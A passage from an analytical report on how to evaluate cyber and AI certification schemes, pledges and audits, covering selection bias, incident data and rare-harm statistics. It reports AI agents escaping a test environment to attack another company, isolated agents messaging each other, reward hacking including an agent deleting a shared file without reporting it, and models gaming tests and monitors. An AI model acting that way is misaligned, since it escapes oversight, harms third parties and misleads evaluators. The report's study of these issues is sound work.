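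Firm size could bias the comparison in either direction. In the year to June 2026, there were about 52 certificates for every 100 large employers but only 1.4 for every 100 of the smallest, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). Larger firms have more computers to attack and more to claim for, so the raw figure understates the benefit if certified policyholders were larger than the others and overstates it if they were smaller. Insurers' screening could also make the figure too low, because an insurer that turns away applicants with poor security leaves only the more careful uncertified firms in the comparison.

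Even if certification had no effect, several biases could combine to produce a large difference in claims. For example, firms that get insurance without seeking it might have half as many incidents as firms that buy it. Certified firms' existing habits might reduce their incidents by another 60 percent, and firms with free policies might be only 40 percent as likely to claim after an incident. Certified firms would then make 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 times as many claims per policy as firms that buy insurance, or 92 percent fewer.

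Those numbers are invented. The controls probably prevent attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 analysis in which the controls dealt with 99 percent of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 smaller firms, the controls fully dealt with 69 percent of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29 percent. But a firm can adopt the controls without getting a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses reported having all five controls, far more than were certified.

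### An evaluation that did not count attacks

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never been certified. They did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and firms may not disclose them. They considered surveying organizations before and after certification but chose a comparison group instead, partly because a before-and-after survey would have meant waiting at least a year. They weighted the uncertified group to resemble the certified one in size and location but could not match the two in more detail. The scheme's own certification bodies sent many of the invitations to certificate holders, which may have favored satisfied customers.

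Among certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organizations that had never certified reported similarly high confidence and understanding, which Pye Tait Consulting attributed to overconfidence. Certificate holders were more worried about attacks, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the uncertified. The evaluation treats this as a sign of greater awareness, but worried firms may be more likely to certify. Only 8 percent of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57 percent found it too hard to judge.

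### Data that would give a causal estimate

In December 2025, the responsible minister, Narayan, told Parliament that his department knew which organizations held certificates but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year, and then repeated the 92 percent figure (*Cybercrime*, 2025).

Insurers could provide much of the missing data. For each policy, researchers would need the dates, the limit, every claim, and whether the firm bought the policy or got it with a certificate. They would also need the firm's turnover, industry, any certification date, and answers to security questions from before it certified. They could then compare the claims of certified and uncertified firms that had the same kind of policy and similar earlier security, over several years before and after certification. Including the earlier years would limit the distortion from firms that certify just after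 an attack.

The free insurance is limited to firms with turnover under £20 million, so a researcher could compare firms just below the limit, which have an extra reason to certify, with firms just above it. The researcher would need a measure of harm other than insurance claims, because the free policy itself gives firms below the limit something to claim on. A £25,000 policy also may not persuade many firms to certify.

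A private-sector mandate comes closer to isolating the effect of certification. St James's Place, a wealth-management company, asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC reports that incidents fell by 80 percent. Selection is less of a problem because the businesses didn't volunteer, but there is no comparison group to show how far incidents would have fallen anyway. Comparing businesses that certified early with those not yet certified would help, unless the most careful ones went first.

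The government could also run a randomized trial. By August 2024 its funded program had given free support to 525 small organizations, including charities, legal-aid firms and, more recently, companies working on AI. If more eligible organizations apply than it can help, officials could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could scan both groups' systems from outside for missing security updates and badly configured firewalls, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites. The results then wouldn't depend on who reports an incident or files a claim, though the scans would miss weaknesses inside a network. Because the program helps organizations fix their systems as well as certify, the trial would measure the combined effect of that help and certification.

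## AI certification schemes in 2026 and who joins them

Firms that sell or use AI can buy certificates similar to Cyber Essentials, and the largest developers have signed several public pledges. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how any of these certificates or pledges affects harm.

Much of what people call AI certification is still a pledge or a plan. Of the schemes below, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 issue certificates. An American hospital accreditor has planned another certification scheme, and California has passed a law for approving AI auditors but hasn't approved any yet. The European Union's code of practice and the White House accord are pledges.

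### Certificates on sale now

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard like ISO 14001. Any organization that develops, sells or uses AI can apply for certification. It must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them and keep checking that its procedures work. The firm chooses and pays an auditor, who returns every year, and the certificate lasts three years. Like older management-system standards, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on harm. The main benefit to the firm is having a certificate to show corporate customers that ask their suppliers how they manage AI.

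The applicant decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four of its services. An evaluator therefore has to link harm to the certified service rather than to the whole company, as the 33/50 researchers had to find out which plants had made a commitment. Selection can also happen inside a firm, if it certifies its best-managed product first.

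Counting the certified firms takes work because ISO doesn't issue the certificates. Some firms announce their certification, as Anthropic did in January 2025, but a list built from press releases would miss those that don't. An evaluator would do better to ask the certifiers for names and dates, as Viswanathan and colleagues did for workplace safety.

AIUC-1 is narrower. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote it for AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a file. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it requires tests of the agent as well as a review of the firm's procedures. The vendor pays. AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer the certificate together with SOC 2, a common audit of data-security controls, and retest the agents every quarter,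 according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai's company sells this kind of assessment, and it issued Anthropic's ISO certificate.)

The certificate is also meant to help a vendor insure against damage its agents cause. Armilla, a Canadian company, similarly assesses AI models before insurers at Lloyd's of London cover losses from the models' errors. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want honest tests, which TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, did not have. That reason is weaker if one company sets the standard and earns the fees while another pays the claims.

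Riskier firms have more reason to buy insurance (adverse selection), so these schemes could attract them unless the tests screen them out. An insured vendor may also take less care.

### California's law for AI auditors

Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, wants governments to approve private bodies called independent verification organizations to assess AI. In 2025 it backed a California bill, SB 813, under which these bodies would have certified AI models and applications and revoked certification from those that fell short. The bill stalled that year, but a much-changed version became law on September 9, 2026.

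The most important change was to the legal protection a company gains, which weakened over the successive drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At first, certification would have been an affirmative defense, so a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have escaped liability by showing that its model was certified at the time. A later draft made it a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

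A strong legal shield would have been worth most to companies that expected lawsuits, so dropping that protection removed one reason for risky firms to join. Dropping the shield also made lawsuit counts easier for evaluators to interpret, because people would have brought fewer lawsuits against certified firms even if those firms caused just as much harm. But companies now have less reason to join, and the law doesn't require them to.

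Companies may pay market rates to the verification organizations that assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a company can still choose its assessor and hire a more lenient one next time. The same arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat until researchers changed it.

It is also unclear how much of the AI itself anyone will test. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares real verification to a crash test and says that checking a company's paperwork is not enough. California expects a verification organization to be able to assess a model's risks. But the law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which is closer to ISO 42001 certification than to a crash test.

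Nobody has joined yet because the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The state has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for approving verification organizations. Each approved organization must report yearly on its methods, funding and governance, but the reports don't have to include the names of the companies assessed, the results or a count of incidents.

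An earlier draft of the law would have been more useful to researchers. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a clause that allowed voluntary pilot programs to evaluate how well the standards worked. The final law has no such clause. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, which researchers could at least use to find out whom to ask for data.

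Virginia has ordered a study of verification organizations, with a report due by November 1, 2026. A New York bill from July would have outside bodies check whether large developers follow the state's transparency and safety rules. In Congress, the proposed Great American AI Act also builds on Fathom's model. Anthropic has called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models. This would remove one source of selection, because the developers of those models could not choose whether to join.

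### A planned certificate for hospitals

The Joint Commission, whose unannounced inspections coincided with slightly fewer deaths, has planned a voluntary certificate for hospitals' use of AI. As a first step, it published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and research group. The guidance asks hospitals to set up oversight of their AI tools, protect patients' data, check for bias, train staff, keep monitoring how well the tools work and report safety problems confidentially.

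The plan was to open the certificate to the more than 22,000 health organizations that the Joint Commission already accredits or certifies. They pay for its existing accreditation and would presumably pay for this too. The hospital, not the AI vendor, would hold the certificate. A hospital with good procedures for detecting poor models could therefore pass while using one.

This scheme has a large advantage for research because most American hospitals already deal with the Joint Commission. A researcher could therefore start with a nearly complete list of the organizations that might join, including those that decline.

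### Europe's code, and who declined it

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Companies that provide these models can sign it to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. About two dozen had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

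Signatories don't receive a certificate. The safety chapter calls for independent evaluators in some cases, but no outside body declares that a signatory has passed. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in return for signing.

A company that declines to sign the code is still bound by the Act, so Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories and can be fined for breaching them. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore measure the effect of signing beyond that of the law, and finding no difference would not show whether the law itself reduces harm.

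### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the same White House lunch, but that neither company signed.

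*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company. First, the company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

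The original text gave no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published these deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
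| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. So a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit. The auditors may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

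The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but so far each company decides what its controls are intended to do. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until they have a common standard and an outside body judges whether each company meets it, the accord is a pledge that includes a promise of audits.

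Trump called the safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies that join gain some public credit and perhaps a delay in regulation. As with Responsible Care, they may also join because they fear that one company's accident will hurt them all.

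### Scoring the promises of 2023

The nearest thing to an evaluation is a study of an earlier pledge, a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures.

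OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure whether companies showed that they had kept their promises. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, while a company can score well by describing a security program that it then neglects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on disclosure, and recommend that companies publish more evidence that outsiders can verify. The scores also don't measure how many thefts, frauds or injuries the commitments prevented.

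The study also has no comparison group, since every company in it had signed. If 16 similar companies that never signed averaged 30 percent, the gap could mean that the pledge led companies to do or disclose more, or that companies that already published a lot were more willing to sign. Scores from before July 2023 would help, but the later signatories had watched the first seven go through the process before they signed, and may have started to copy them.

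This work is useful for holding companies to their commitments, and the same method would suit the 2026 accord. But the method can't show whether either pledge makes AI safer.

### Which developers join depends on the terms

If companies joined pledges because they cared more about safety than their rivals did, we would expect the same ones to join each time. The record is messier than that:

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | EU code, by August 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
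|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |

Meta, the clearest case, turned down a European code tied to a law with fines. A year later, its chief executive was the main author of an American accord with no penalties, according to the reporting Stan describes. Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. Companies seem to judge each pledge by its terms and its politics, so we can infer little about the selection effect in one pledge from the selection effect in another.

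A simple comparison of members and non-members of the 2026 accord would probably make the members look riskier. The signatories include the developers of several of the most powerful and widely used models, which have more opportunities to cause harm. They have also been reporting their own failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. A developer that searches less thoroughly for such incidents, or doesn't report them, will have a cleaner record.

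The timing creates an error in the other direction. These companies signed after an unusually bad summer, so regression to the mean could make the accord look effective in a before-and-after comparison. (Models are also changing so fast that incidents might rise anyway.)

Microsoft and Amazon are a poor comparison group. Both sell access to models made by companies that signed the accord, so their customers would also receive any benefit from it.

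### Deployers are more likely to sort by care

Among the thousands of firms that use AI in products and workplaces, selection will probably look more like the familiar kind, in which careful firms join. As in Spence's model, adding ISO 42001 costs less for a company that already has a security certificate than for one starting from nothing, because it has staff who can write procedures and deal with auditors.

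In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had checked it for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to do these checks, and they could also most easily afford a certificate. If these hospitals join a certification scheme first, its members will probably have fewer AI errors per use than other hospitals even before any audit.

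Big customers could weaken this pattern. If a bank requires a certificate from every AI supplier, careless suppliers will have to apply too. They may resemble the suppliers that certified under pressure from Ford, GM and Toyota.

The type of product can reverse the pattern altogether. AIUC-1 is for agents, and an agent that can move money has more ways to do damage than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. Suppose uncertified agents cause 8 incidents per million uses and chatbots cause 2, and certification reduces the agents' rate to 6. If a fifth of uncertified AI use involves agents and the rest involves chatbots, the uncertified average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. With the same split of the gap as before:

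$$6-3.2=(6-8)+(8-3.2)=-2+4.8=2.8$$

In this example, certified products look almost twice as dangerous, even though certification prevented a quarter of their incidents. Comparing agents only with other agents corrects the error here, but a vendor whose agent can issue refunds of up to $10,000 may want a certificate more than a vendor whose agent has a $50 limit. An evaluator would need to record what each agent was allowed to do before its vendor applied for certification.

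## Counting the harm that deployed AI systems cause

An evaluator who knows what permissions each agent had still has to find out how much harm it did. The 33/50 studies could use compulsory reports of toxic releases, and the forest studies could use satellite images, but AI has no comparable source of data. Such a source would have to cover certified and uncertified firms in the same way and be outside the certified firms' control. It would also need a denominator, such as the number of uses, users or deployments, because a product with a billion uses will probably have more incidents than one with a thousand, even if it is much safer.

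Each of the available sources falls short somewhere:

| Source | Firms covered | Who controls the record | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Mostly those in the news | Journalists and volunteers | None |
| Reports required by law | Those the law names, certified or not | The firm files, the regulator keeps | None, unless the regulator also collects usage |
| Insurance claims | Those with the right policy | The insurer | Policies, not uses |
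| Lawsuits | Those worth suing | Claimants and courts | None |
| Hospital and workplace records | Every site in the system | The hospital or employer | Patients or workers |
| Tests by outsiders | Any product the tester can get | The tester | Test runs, not real uses |

### What the existing records miss

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to estimate whether AI now causes more or fewer incidents per use than it used to. Their count of incidents combines a public database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures, such as the number of accounts banned. By 2025, this count had grown to 3.8 times its 2023 level and their index of usage to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout works for AIUC, which sells the AIUC-1 certificate, but the paper openly describes its figures as rough.

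If that fall is even roughly right, a firm certified in 2023 could have reported a large improvement by 2025 that certification did not cause.

The choice of denominator matters almost as much. Incidents in the public database fell by 91 percent relative to business spending on AI models from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's moderation reports fell by only 12.5 percent relative to the number of ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, are a particularly poor denominator. Newer models may use many times more of them to reason through the same job, so harm per token can fall while harm per job stays the same. Jobs, such as refunds issued or scans read, would be a better denominator.

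Counting incidents isn't simple either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated had been exchanging messages. This could be counted as one incident or as 1,200. A plain count also gives a wrongly promised refund the same weight as a death.

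*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe and 1,468 as negligible. But nobody has verified the complaints, and they come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers gather, so an agent popular with programmers will collect more complaints than one that hospital clerks use. Some failures will go unreported because an agent can produce plausible wrong answers for months without anyone noticing.

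Laws could produce better data. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk uses of AI or general-purpose models, but Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will go only to regulators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, but only from developers of the most powerful models, not from the thousands of firms that deploy them. Even with every report, a researcher would have very few developers to compare.

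Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity encourages candor, but anonymous reports can't be used to evaluate certification unless each one records whether the product was certified at the time. Alternatively, a regulator could let researchers link names to certificates on the regulator's computers, much as the Census Bureau did for Climate Wise.

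Insurers have money at stake and see losses that never reach the press. However, ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies currently cover most AI risk, so a claim may not identify AI as the cause. Bauer (2026) reports in *Insuring the Fallback* that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm with that exclusion may make fewer claims without causing any less harm. If certified firms can buy special AI cover and others can't, certification will appear to increase claims. As with the 92 percent figure for Cyber Essentials, claim counts mean little unless we know which firms held which policies.

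Lawsuits are public, but they are filed well after the harm occurs, and many end in private settlements. The number filed over advanced AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, reflecting lawyers' interest as well as harm. Large companies are also more worth suing and are the most likely to be able to afford a certificate.

Hospital and workplace records may be the closest thing AI has to the toxics inventory. Hospitals count deaths and errors among all their patients, whichever AI vendor they use. But these totals dilute the harm that AI causes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors a year and an AI tool contributes to 20 of them. If certification halved those 20, the total would fall by only 1 percent, which ordinary variation would hide. These records are more useful where AI does most of a task, such as the first reading of every chest X-ray, and where a later diagnosis can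 reveal its mistakes.

### When certification changes what firms report

Certification can distort counts of harm by changing how much firms report, which researchers call reporting bias. Danish safety officials suspected that this had happened with workplace accidents. An auditor may require an AI firm to keep better logs and give customers a way to complain, which could increase reported harm, but the threat of losing the certificate gives the firm a reason to report less.

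Suppose certification cuts a firm's true incidents from 100 to 70 a year, while the share it reports rises from 40 to 70 percent. Recorded incidents then rise from 40 to 49, a 22.5 percent increase, even though true incidents fell by 30 percent.

Let H be true incidents, s the share reported and R = sH the recorded number, with 0 for the firm without a certificate and 1 for the firm with one. Then

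$$\frac{H_1}{H_0}=\frac{R_1/R_0}{s_1/s_0}=\frac{49/40}{0.70/0.40}=\frac{1.225}{1.75}=0.70$$

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two reporting shares. If certified firms always report twice as large a share as other firms, the result is the same whether the shares are 40 and 20 percent or 80 and 40. A change that affects all firms equally, such as greater press interest in AI, also cancels out when a researcher compares certified firms with uncertified ones.

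Nobody will know the shares exactly, but a plausible range for each gives a range for the effect:

$$\frac{R_1}{R_0}\cdot\frac{s_0^{\min}}{s_1^{\max}}\;\le\;\frac{H_1}{H_0}\;\le\;\frac{R_1}{R_0}\cdot\frac{s_0^{\max}}{s_1^{\min}}$$

If the firm reported between 30 and 50 percent of incidents before and between 60 and 80 percent afterwards, the ratio lies between 0.46 and 1.02. Certification may have cut harm by more than half or done nothing. Narrow the ranges to 35–45 and 65–75 percent, and the ratio lies between 0.57 and 0.85, a reduction of at least 15 percent. Better knowledge of reporting can therefore settle a question that more incident reports could not. (These ranges leave out chance variation in the counts, which would widen them.)

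Sometimes it is enough to make the weaker assumption that certification never leads firms to report a smaller share of their incidents. In that case, if recorded incidents fall by 20 percent, true incidents must have fallen by at least 20 percent. But when recorded incidents rise, as in the example, we can conclude only that true incidents rose by no more than 22.5 percent. The assumption is least believable when a firm can lose its certificate over a reported incident.

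A researcher can estimate the share of incidents a firm reports by finding incidents through another source and checking how many the firm reported. If a customer survey finds 30 incidents and the firm reported 12 of them, the firm seems to report about 40 percent. The true share is probably lower, because incidents that customers remember are also harder for the firm to ignore. The survey should cover both certified and uncertified firms, because differences in reporting between the two groups distort the comparison.

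### Finding out about the hidden cases

Another way to deal with missing data is to assume a limit on how different the hidden cases could be from the observed ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that is testing a model for predicting complications within 30 days but doesn't learn what happened to patients who got later care elsewhere. Statisticians call this a selective-labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

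Mansouri assumes that the odds of the outcome among hidden cases differ from the odds among similar observed cases by at most a chosen factor, Γ. If p is the observed rate, the hidden rate must lie in this range:

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}\;\le\;p_{\text{hidden}}\;\le\;\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

Suppose an AI tool advises on 1,000 similar patients. The hospital can follow 600 of them, and 10 percent of those come to harm. With Γ = 2, the rate among the other 400 is between 5.3 and 18.2 percent, so the overall rate is between 8.1 and 13.3 percent. A larger group with the same follow-up rate would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the patients the hospital cannot follow. A vendor and its critics will probably choose different values of Γ, but they can see how much their conclusions depend on that choice.

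Tracing some of the hidden patients narrows the range. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much each outcome could change the estimated risk per dollar spent finding it. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, recovering about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity, compared with 16 percent when cases were chosen at random. The comparison slightly understates the value of random choice, because the method doesn't use the recovered outcomes to learn about those still hidden. An evaluator who traced 60 of the 400 missing patients at random could use their harm rate to estimate the rate for the rest, and would no longer need Γ.

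Records of successes have a similar gap. Bauer's model of professionals who catch an AI system's mistakes for their clients includes failures that the clients can't prove. Suppose the AI makes 100 mistakes, staff catch 80, and clients can prove only 10 of the remaining 20. The recorded success rate is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent, but the true rate is 80 percent. Bauer finds that researchers can correct the record because the exaggeration follows a known factor. Here, they would need to know that clients can prove half of the failures. If certification requires better logs that let clients prove all 20, the recorded success rate drops to 80 percent even though the staff are as good as before.

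### Tests that outsiders run

An outside tester can give every product the same tasks and watch every run, without waiting for firms to report. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results on 17 such tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan keeps this test's 25 scenarios private so that they stay out of models' training data. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

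OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The 55-point gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from the same company, is too large to be chance, but small gaps could be, since the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

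A certificate for the whole company would hide that gap. If 90 percent of a firm's customers used a model like Neon and the rest used one like Flash, the average cheating rate would be 13.5 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be 57.3 percent. The average could also fall sharply because customers switched from the model like Flash to the one like Neon, and a careless evaluator would credit the certificate for the drop. Certificates and harm data should both name the model and version.

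The ranking also depends on the hazard, so a buyer who wants a safe agent has to decide which hazards matter. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Test scores may not carry over to real use, particularly when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A certified agent with an excellent solo score could therefore behave badly in a company that also runs uncertified agents. Comparing certified and uncertified agents inside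 that company would then understate what certification could achieve if every agent were certified.

Testers also miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, also warns that its cheating figures include only what its tool detected. If certified agents are better at concealing their cheating, they create the same problem as firms that report less, and the same formula applies with the detection rate in place of s.

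Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask for stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's detailed standard doesn't cover pending job offers or past consulting, and can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Financial ties can also be indirect. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38 percent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI and Anthropic employees.

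The main danger in a study of certification is that testers will treat certified firms differently. If a tester misses half the failures at every firm, the percentage gap between firms stays the same. Not telling scorers which products are certified would remove much of this danger and cost very little.

### Why the entrance exam can't measure the effect

The certifier's own test is a poor measure of harm for this purpose, even though every certified product already has a score. Firms get the certificate by doing well on that test, so certified products will have good scores even if certification does nothing.

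Luck alone can produce a large gap between certified and uncertified products. Suppose every product on the market cheats in exactly 10 percent of runs, and the certifier gives each one 50 runs and passes those that cheat at most twice. About 11 percent will pass. On average, those products will have cheated in 3.3 percent of their test runs, compared with 10.8 percent for the products that fail. In fresh runs, the certified products would cheat about 10 percent of the time, which is regression to the mean again. A vendor that may take the test five times has a 45 percent chance of passing at least once.

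Firms will also prepare for the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests that check whether they behave as intended. The hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal likewise improved far more clearly on the accreditor's own criteria than on separate measures of care.

Evaluators need to run a second test for the same kind of harm on both certified and uncertified products, using tasks that neither the firms nor the certifier has seen. If certified products improve by 8 points on the certifier's test and 2 points on the hidden one, the 2-point gain is the better estimate of how much customers benefited. Gray Swan's private scenarios could serve as the hidden test, but they would lose much of their value if a certifier adopted them as its certification test.

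### Harms too rare to count

Certification's supporters often care most about disasters that have never happened, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Outcome data say very little about these. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

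$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Twenty developers that operate for five years without a disaster provide 100 developer-years of data. The upper limit on each developer's risk of disaster is then about 3 percent a year, which would be alarming. If ten of the developers were certified and ten were not, the upper limit for each group would be about 6 percent a year, and there would be no evidence about which group was safer.

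Collecting data for more years doesn't help much. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent at an uncertified firm and certification halves it. A study would need roughly 4,700 firm-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten firms in each group, that would take 470 years.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and the risk stays constant. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a single flaw could affect thousands of firms at once. A thousand firms using the same model without a disaster therefore provide much less evidence of safety than a thousand firms using separate models. Trout and colleagues also estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, last year's clean record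 comes from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can.

Researchers can instead measure things that happen more often than disasters and should come earlier in the causal chain. They could measure how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, how well a company protects its model weights, or how often there are near misses, such as an agent reaching an outside system before anyone stops it. These measures can show whether certification changed a precaution. Researchers would still need to establish whether that precaution prevents disasters, and by how much.

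In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. But an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has a 51 percent chance of getting through at least once with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95 percent chance with Gemini 4 Neon. After 200 attempts, the chances are 94 percent and nearly 100 percent. A certificate that reduced the success rate per attempt fourfold would therefore stop many casual attackers but few persistent ones, unless the company also detected repeated attempts and closed the account.

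An intermediate measure can also miss a real benefit. When inspectors visited American hospitals, deaths fell slightly, but an evaluator who looked only at infection rates and the standard safety measures would have missed it. Before researchers can trust an intermediate measure, they need past cases in which it rose and fell with the harm, and there have been too few catastrophes to check this. Cotra notes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

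The least useful measures are those that firms can satisfy with little effort. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, so the number of completed audits would be a poor measure of discrimination.

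Near misses are probably the best stand-in for serious harm, because they involve real systems in real use and take fewer assumptions to connect to it. But companies also have the most reason to hide them. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme will persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it five days before OpenAI confirmed its own involvement, but a near miss may have no victim to disclose it.

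## Which designs could work for AI, judged one by one

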